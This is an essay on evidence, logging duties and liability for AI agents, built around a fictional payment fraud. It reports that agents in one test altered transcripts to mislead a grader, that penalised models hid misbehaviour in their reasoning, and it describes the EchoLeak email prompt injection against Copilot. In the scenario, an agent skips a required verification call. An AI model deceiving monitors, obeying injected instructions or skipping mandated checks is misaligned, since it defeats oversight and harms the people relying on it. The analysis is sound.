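### Should a missing log count against whoever controlled it?

Yao proposes a standard of care that would close this loophole. The developer or deployer that controls the logging would have to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state. Missing, selective or self-serving logs would be evidence of a defective design, and could justify an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to the party that controlled the logging.

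Shifting the burden of proof to the firm is easier to defend than drawing an inference from a missing record. A firm that never kept a log may have had nothing to hide, so the missing log is weak evidence of what happened on the night of the payment. But the firm could easily have recorded the bank's reply and the merchant had no way to, so it seems fair that the firm should bear the consequences of the uncertainty it created.

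An American precedent is *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), in which workers could not prove their exact hours because their employer had kept inadequate records. The U.S. Supreme Court let them prove their hours by reasonable inference, after which the employer had to produce better evidence or pay. But that employer had a statutory duty to keep the records. Few businesses that use agents have a comparable duty, so a court would have to create one through negligence law or wait for a legislature to impose one.

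Yao's proposal also needs to account for who controlled the record-keeping. A court should draw an inference against the building firm for missing tool results if the firm turned off the feature that saved them, but not if the developer's software could not save them.

### The European rule

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which makes manufacturers liable for defective software, goes further than Rule 37(e) but within a narrower field.

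Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which would be very useful to a claimant who would otherwise have to interpret a million lines of logs. American litigants can already demand a wide range of documents, so the two systems differ mainly in what happens when the defendant does not produce the evidence.

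Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but in some cases the court must presume the defect or the link. It must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

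Suppose a woman asks an agent to remove duplicates from her photo collection, and it deletes twenty years of family pictures. The directive covers this loss. If the manufacturer has the log and refuses an order to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the manufacturer never kept a log, it can argue that it had nothing "at its disposal", and courts in different countries may disagree about that. But a court could still presume a defect, because the deletion may well count as an obvious malfunction, and the lack of a log makes it easier for her to show that proving her case is excessively difficult. The manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption without the log, which might have shown that she confirmed the deletion of the whole folder.

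| | Rule 37(e) | Yao's proposal | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to worry | Any party to a federal civil case | The developer or deployer that controlled the logging | Mainly the product's manufacturer |
| Log deleted after a dispute began | Cure for the harm; adverse inference or defeat if the party intended to deprive the other side | Adverse inference or shifted burden | Probably a presumption of defect, though "at its disposal" leaves room for argument |
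| Log never made | No penalty | Adverse inference or shifted burden | Can help the claimant to obtain a presumption |
| Must the claimant prove intent? | Yes, for the severe penalties | No | No |

The EU directive gives manufacturers a stronger reason than Rule 37(e) does to create logs and keep them. They can lose a case for lack of a record even if they never meant to hide anything, and a good log is often their best way to rebut a presumption. Rule 37(e) does more to deter someone from destroying a log during a lawsuit, because a judge can end the case in response. But it favors companies that keep few records in the first place. Yao's proposal would reach more defendants than either, including firms that only use agents, but no court has adopted it.

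The directive would probably not cover the timber merchant's missing $48,000, even in Europe. Until American states adopt something like Yao's rule, the building firm has a good reason to keep its agent's log once the merchant complains, but much less reason to create a useful log before then.

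## What must be recorded now, and what would be enough?

Few American laws mention AI agents, and none of those discussed so far requires the building firm to save what its payment agent read before paying. According to Baker McKenzie, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have issued non-binding guidance urging organisations to log and monitor their agents. The main duties written specifically for AI come from the EU's AI Act and from incident-reporting laws in California and New York.

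### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules cover *high-risk* systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and systems in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for *remote biometric identification*, such as recognising faces from a street camera. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include the input to a search that found no match, although a court may need to examine a missed match.

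The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, places the same duty on deployers. Data-protection law can override the minimum, and banks keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

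None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Six months is short for a legal dispute. The same regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years to act on infringements by the companies it supervises. If six months is long enough for a system's purpose, the company could lawfully delete a log four and a half years before that deadline. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but that doesn't help if the log has already been deleted.

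Article 12 requires a log of events, not of beliefs. It does not mention retrieved documents, saved notes or reasoning text, although a provider may need to log some of them so that risks can be identified. Zhao and colleagues observe that the article also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Article 26 is more useful for showing what people knew, because it requires deployers to assign human oversight to someone competent. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* argues that an organisational chart does not prove such oversight. A deployer needs to name the reviewer, specify when that person must intervene and who they report problems to, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

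A purchasing agent that pays suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so even a European building firm would probably have no duty under these articles to log its agent's activity.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, dated 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The report must give the date and nature of the incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

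New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- someone's unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
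- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

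The Hugging Face attack happened before the New York law took effect, but it is a good test of the definition. Nobody was killed or injured, and nobody has reported damage approaching $1 billion, so only the provision on deception might have applied. Some agents had altered their transcripts to mislead a grader that they wrongly believed would read them. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. A regulator would still have to decide whether the agents were subverting OpenAI's monitoring or just cheating on a test, and whether this demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

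Of these reporting duties, only the deception provision clearly depends on something like an agent's belief. If a model tells its developer that a monitor is running when it isn't, the statement may be an honest error, but it looks deceptive if the model had just read that the monitor was off.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also depends on what the developer knew. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. To show that a report was late, the state would need the alerts and staff messages from the days before it. The report itself only has to contain the date and a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

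Large developers must also send New York summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These could become good evidence of what a company knew about a danger before it caused harm. But New York exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from its public-records law, so a victim could not obtain them through a public-records request.

Neither law would help the timber merchant, because the building firm does not develop frontier models and the $48,000 loss is about one twenty-thousandth of New York's threshold for property damage.

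### What aircraft recorders capture

Aviation has kept separate records of events and beliefs for decades. An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, while its cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said. In 2009, an Air France jet stalled and fell into the Atlantic. The data recorder showed that a pilot repeatedly pulled the nose up, which made the stall worse. The voice recorder showed that the crew were confused about their speed, and included a remark that they seemed to be going crazily fast. Investigators needed both recordings to understand why a trained pilot would do the wrong thing for several minutes.

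Aviation investigators also look for causes outside the cockpit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the industry's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An AI agent's run record mostly covers the acts and some of the conditions. Evidence about supervision and the organisation is in emails, budgets and complaints, where a court would also look for scienter.

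Aviation investigations aim to prevent the next crash, so the law protects some of their evidence from litigants. In the United States, parties to a damages claim cannot use the safety board's official accident reports, and the law restricts their access to cockpit voice recordings. This encourages candour, but protecting run records in the same way would defeat the purpose of keeping them for a court. It would be better to protect confidential reports of near misses and leave the underlying logs available to claimants.

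### What investigators would need

Ezell and colleagues adapt aviation's approach to AI agents. They look for causes in the system's design, in the context in which it worked, and in four kinds of *cognitive error*, by which they mean visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and not states of a humanlike mind. The timber payment could have involved any of the four:

- **Observation:** the agent overlooked the bank's "no match" reply.
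- **Understanding:** it took the reply to be a matter of spelling.
- **Decision-making:** it recognised the danger but put speed first.
- **Action execution:** it tried to stop the payment but sent the wrong command.

These distinctions can affect whether the developer or the firm is liable.

The same paper discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Public accounts do not establish whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a trusted user's request or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and any reasoning text.

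Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies put a limited, redacted account in an incident report and retain much more for investigators. Companies would keep the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, and a history of changes to the system. For each tool, they would record how the agent gained access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Replaying a run would also require the model's settings, including those that control randomness.

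Some current proposals for logging standards require much less. Zhao and colleagues found that a draft internet standard for agents sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A log entry for a bank transfer could meet that minimum without including the account number.

### From legal question to record

The table below lists proposed records for the three bodies of doctrine. Its retention periods are based on common American time limits for bringing a case, which are four years for disputes over the sale of goods and five for most federal crimes. Securities fraud claims expire five years after the violation at the latest. Limits for negligence vary by state, so the table uses four years as a compromise.

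| Doctrine | Fact to prove | Field that shows it | Who should write it | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | What the accused person saw | The exact screen, with the time | The approval system | 5 years |
| Mistake | What an agent treated as the terms of a contract | The complete model input, with the source document | The software that runs the agent | 4 years |
| Mistake | What the other side knew | Its agent's price comparisons and its staff's messages | The other side's agent software and mail server | 4 years |
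| Reliance | Where the information came from | A copy of the source, its sender or address, and every later summary | The mail server or retrieval software, and the memory system | 4 years |
| Reliance | What contradicted it | The full reply from each check | The service that did the check, with a copy in the run record | 4 years |
| Reliance | Which precautions were available, and whether anyone took them | The policy and permissions in force, and the phone log | The policy, permission and phone systems | 4 years |
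| Scienter | Who received a warning, and when | Its exact wording, its recipients, and when each one opened it | The mail or alert system | 5 years |
| Scienter | Why nobody acted on it | The history of alert settings, with the author of each change | An administration log that those authors cannot edit | 5 years |
| Scienter | What staff already knew | Earlier incidents, complaints, reviews and log searches | The staff concerned, in a dated system | 5 years |

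Reasoning text is not in the table because it rarely proves any of these facts on its own, but it is still worth saving with the model's input.

### One payment, three records

Suppose the building firm owes 48,000 euros to an Austrian sawmill, and American law governs their contract. The firm's policy requires a phone call to the number on file after any change of bank details.

| Time | Event |
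|---|---|
| 4 May, 14.20 | A thief who has broken into the sawmill's mailbox emails new bank details from its real address |
| 4 May, 14.21 | The purchasing agent saves a note: "New bank details confirmed by supplier" |
| 8 May, 16.40 | An alert reaches the accounts team's shared mailbox: "Bank details changed, no call-back recorded" |
| 8 May, 16.55 | The accounts manager approves 41 payments on a screen that reads "details confirmed", without opening the alert |
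| 11 May, 2.10 | The agent reads the policy, but writes that the supplier's confirmation makes a call unnecessary |
| 11 May, 2.12 | The agent pays the thief |
| 18 May, 9.05 | The finance chief opens the alert and asks a colleague by email whether anyone rang the sawmill; the colleague replies that nobody did |
| 22 May | The finance chief signs an insurance claim stating that the firm made the call |

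Three disputes follow. A prosecutor suspects the accounts manager of knowingly paying the thief, the sawmill wants its money, and the insurer accuses the firm of fraud. The table gives a plausible result for each, assuming the court can divide the sawmill's loss according to fault. The euro figures are based on invented percentages.

| Dispute | Payment log only | Full run record | Run record, independent logs and preserved model |
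|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: did the accounts manager know? | Not proved | Not proved, and the screen supports her | Probably an honest mistake |
| Reliance: who bears the loss? | Firm €48,000 | Firm €33,600; sawmill €14,400 | Firm €24,000; sawmill €14,400; developer €9,600 |
| Scienter: did the firm knowingly mislead its insurer? | Not proved | Not proved | Proved to the civil standard |

The payment log records the amount, the account, the time and the accounts manager's approval. That is not enough to convict her, because the prosecutor has to prove that she knew whose account it was. The run record helps her because it shows that her screen displayed "details confirmed". The mail server's log shows that nobody had opened the alert before the payment, which removes the prosecutor's best argument, but no company log can rule out a private arrangement between her and the thief.

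Paying the wrong person does not normally cancel a debt, so the firm starts its dispute with the sawmill at a disadvantage. To shift part of the loss, it has to show that the sawmill's poor email security contributed to the fraud. With only a payment log, the firm cannot show which message the agent acted on, while the sawmill can testify that nobody called. The full run record contains the thief's email and the sawmill's genuine address, so the court assigns 30% of the loss to the sawmill. The same record proves that the agent had read the policy and skipped the call, so the firm bears the other 70%, but it is still 14,400 euros better off than it would be with only the payment log.

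The preserved model lets an investigator test why the agent skipped the call. In 30 replays with the original note, the agent skips the call 27 times. When the investigator changes the note to "New bank details received by email, not verified", it skips the call only 4 times. This suggests that about 85% of the skipped calls depended on the note's wording ((27 − 4) ÷ 27 ≈ 0.85). If the developer's memory software had turned an unverified email into a confirmation, the court might assign 20% of the loss to the developer and reduce the firm's share to 50%. The developer could fairly reply that the firm should have blocked any payment without a recorded call.

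The insurer can prove from the sawmill's testimony that the claim form was false, but a payment log won't prove that anyone at the firm knew this. The run record shows that the alert went out, which might be enough if a court treated the agent's knowledge as the firm's. Most courts, though, would look for a person who knew. The independent logs identify the finance chief, who learned on 18 May that nobody had rung the sawmill, then signed the form four days later.

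The insurer could win the fraud case with only the finance chief's emails and the claim form. The preserved model adds nothing to that case, and the run record adds very little. A firm that saves everything its agent writes but deletes staff emails after a week is keeping the wrong records for proving scienter.

### The costs of keeping so much

**Privacy.** The purchasing agent reads a shared inbox, so its complete input might include a colleague's sick note. EU data-protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the AI Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That baseline does not cover a purchasing agent that is not high-risk, so the firm would need another justification, such as defending itself against legal claims. This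 would reasonably justify keeping the thief's email for four years, but not the sick note. The best solution is to stop the agent from reading irrelevant messages.

Some companies avoid the problem by storing nothing. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected violations of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. A firm with such an agreement has to keep its own copy of the inputs and outputs, because the model's developer may not have one.

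**Privilege.** American law generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. A log that software creates in the ordinary course of business does not become privileged because a lawyer later asks for it. But the log may contain privileged messages that the agent read, and someone would have to find and remove these before handing it over. A federal judge can order that disclosing a privileged message in the case does not waive the privilege.

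**Trade secrets.** A full run record may reveal a developer's system prompt and the software around its model. New York's rules for published safety documents suggest a way to handle this. A developer may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as that protection allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. A court could also let an expert inspect the material at the developer's offices, but that would take longer and cost more, which is a burden in a dispute over 48,000 euros.

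**Storage.** Text takes up little space. If each payment involves 40 model calls, each with an input of 50,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, the inputs for one payment take up 8 megabytes. At 400 payments a month, five years of records would fill 192 gigabytes and cost about 4 euros a month to store, at a monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte. A company that made a million such payments a day would pay about 292,000 euros a month after five years, although compression would reduce the cost considerably because successive inputs repeat much of the same text.

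Storing an old model is also cheap. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which costs about 40 euros a month at the same price. Keeping the old software and suitable computers available to run it costs much more. The developer is in the best position to do this, since one preserved copy could serve thousands of customers.

If companies know that judges will read an agent's reasoning, they may train agents to write reasoning that looks careful. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the misbehaviour. An agent trained to write "I have considered the payment policy" before every transfer would produce a log that looked careful but was worthless as evidence. Developers should therefore save reasoning text without rewarding or punishing models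 for what it says, and disclose any training that did so. They would give up a tempting way to improve behaviour, but the reasoning would remain more useful to courts and to their own safety staff.

### A proposal for three tiers

Recording everything about every agent would be excessive, and a payment log is plainly too little. The tiers below are a proposal, not existing law. Their thresholds are judgements that a regulator or insurer could adjust.

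| Stakes | Examples | What to save | Independent record | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Research, drafts, and cancellable orders under €500 | Each action with its full details, source addresses and the model version | None beyond ordinary business records | 6 months |
| Medium | Larger payments, contracts, and changes to customers' accounts | Complete inputs, tool results and available reasoning for each step leading to an outside action; the sources of saved notes; approval screens; alerts | Bank, mail, phone and approval logs that the agent cannot edit | 6 months, or 5 years after a trigger |
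| High | Physical danger, access to other companies' systems, and commitments above €250,000 | The medium record for the whole run, plus all settings and a preserved model version | The same logs, plus regular hashes of the run record held by an outside party | At least 5 years |

The firm would extend a medium-stakes record's retention to five years if a supplier's bank details changed, a check failed, the agent skipped a rule, an important alert went unopened for a day, or somebody complained. The sawmill payment would meet several of these conditions. If 10 of the firm's 400 monthly payments met at least one, it would keep 120 full records from each year for five years, instead of 4,800.

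Triggers can miss the worst failures. If an intruder altered the supplier database, every check might still pass. But the firm would have the full record for six months, and an unpaid supplier will usually complain well before that period ends. Slower harms, such as a small overcharge on every invoice, could go unnoticed for longer, so the firm should also keep a random sample of ordinary runs for five years.

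Companies might split large payments to stay below a threshold, so the limits should apply to the monthly total for each supplier. Small firms should not have to design any of this themselves, so developers could supply the medium tier as the default setting and record who turned it off.

For the sawmill payment, the medium tier would preserve almost everything the court used except the model. Without replays, the firm might fail to recover the 9,600 euros from the developer. If that happened once in ten years, a preserved model would be worth 960 euros a year to the firm, which is probably less than a single customer would have to pay to keep one in working order. A developer could spread that cost over thousands of customers, so developers should have the duty to preserve models, even where a firm's own stakes are only medium.
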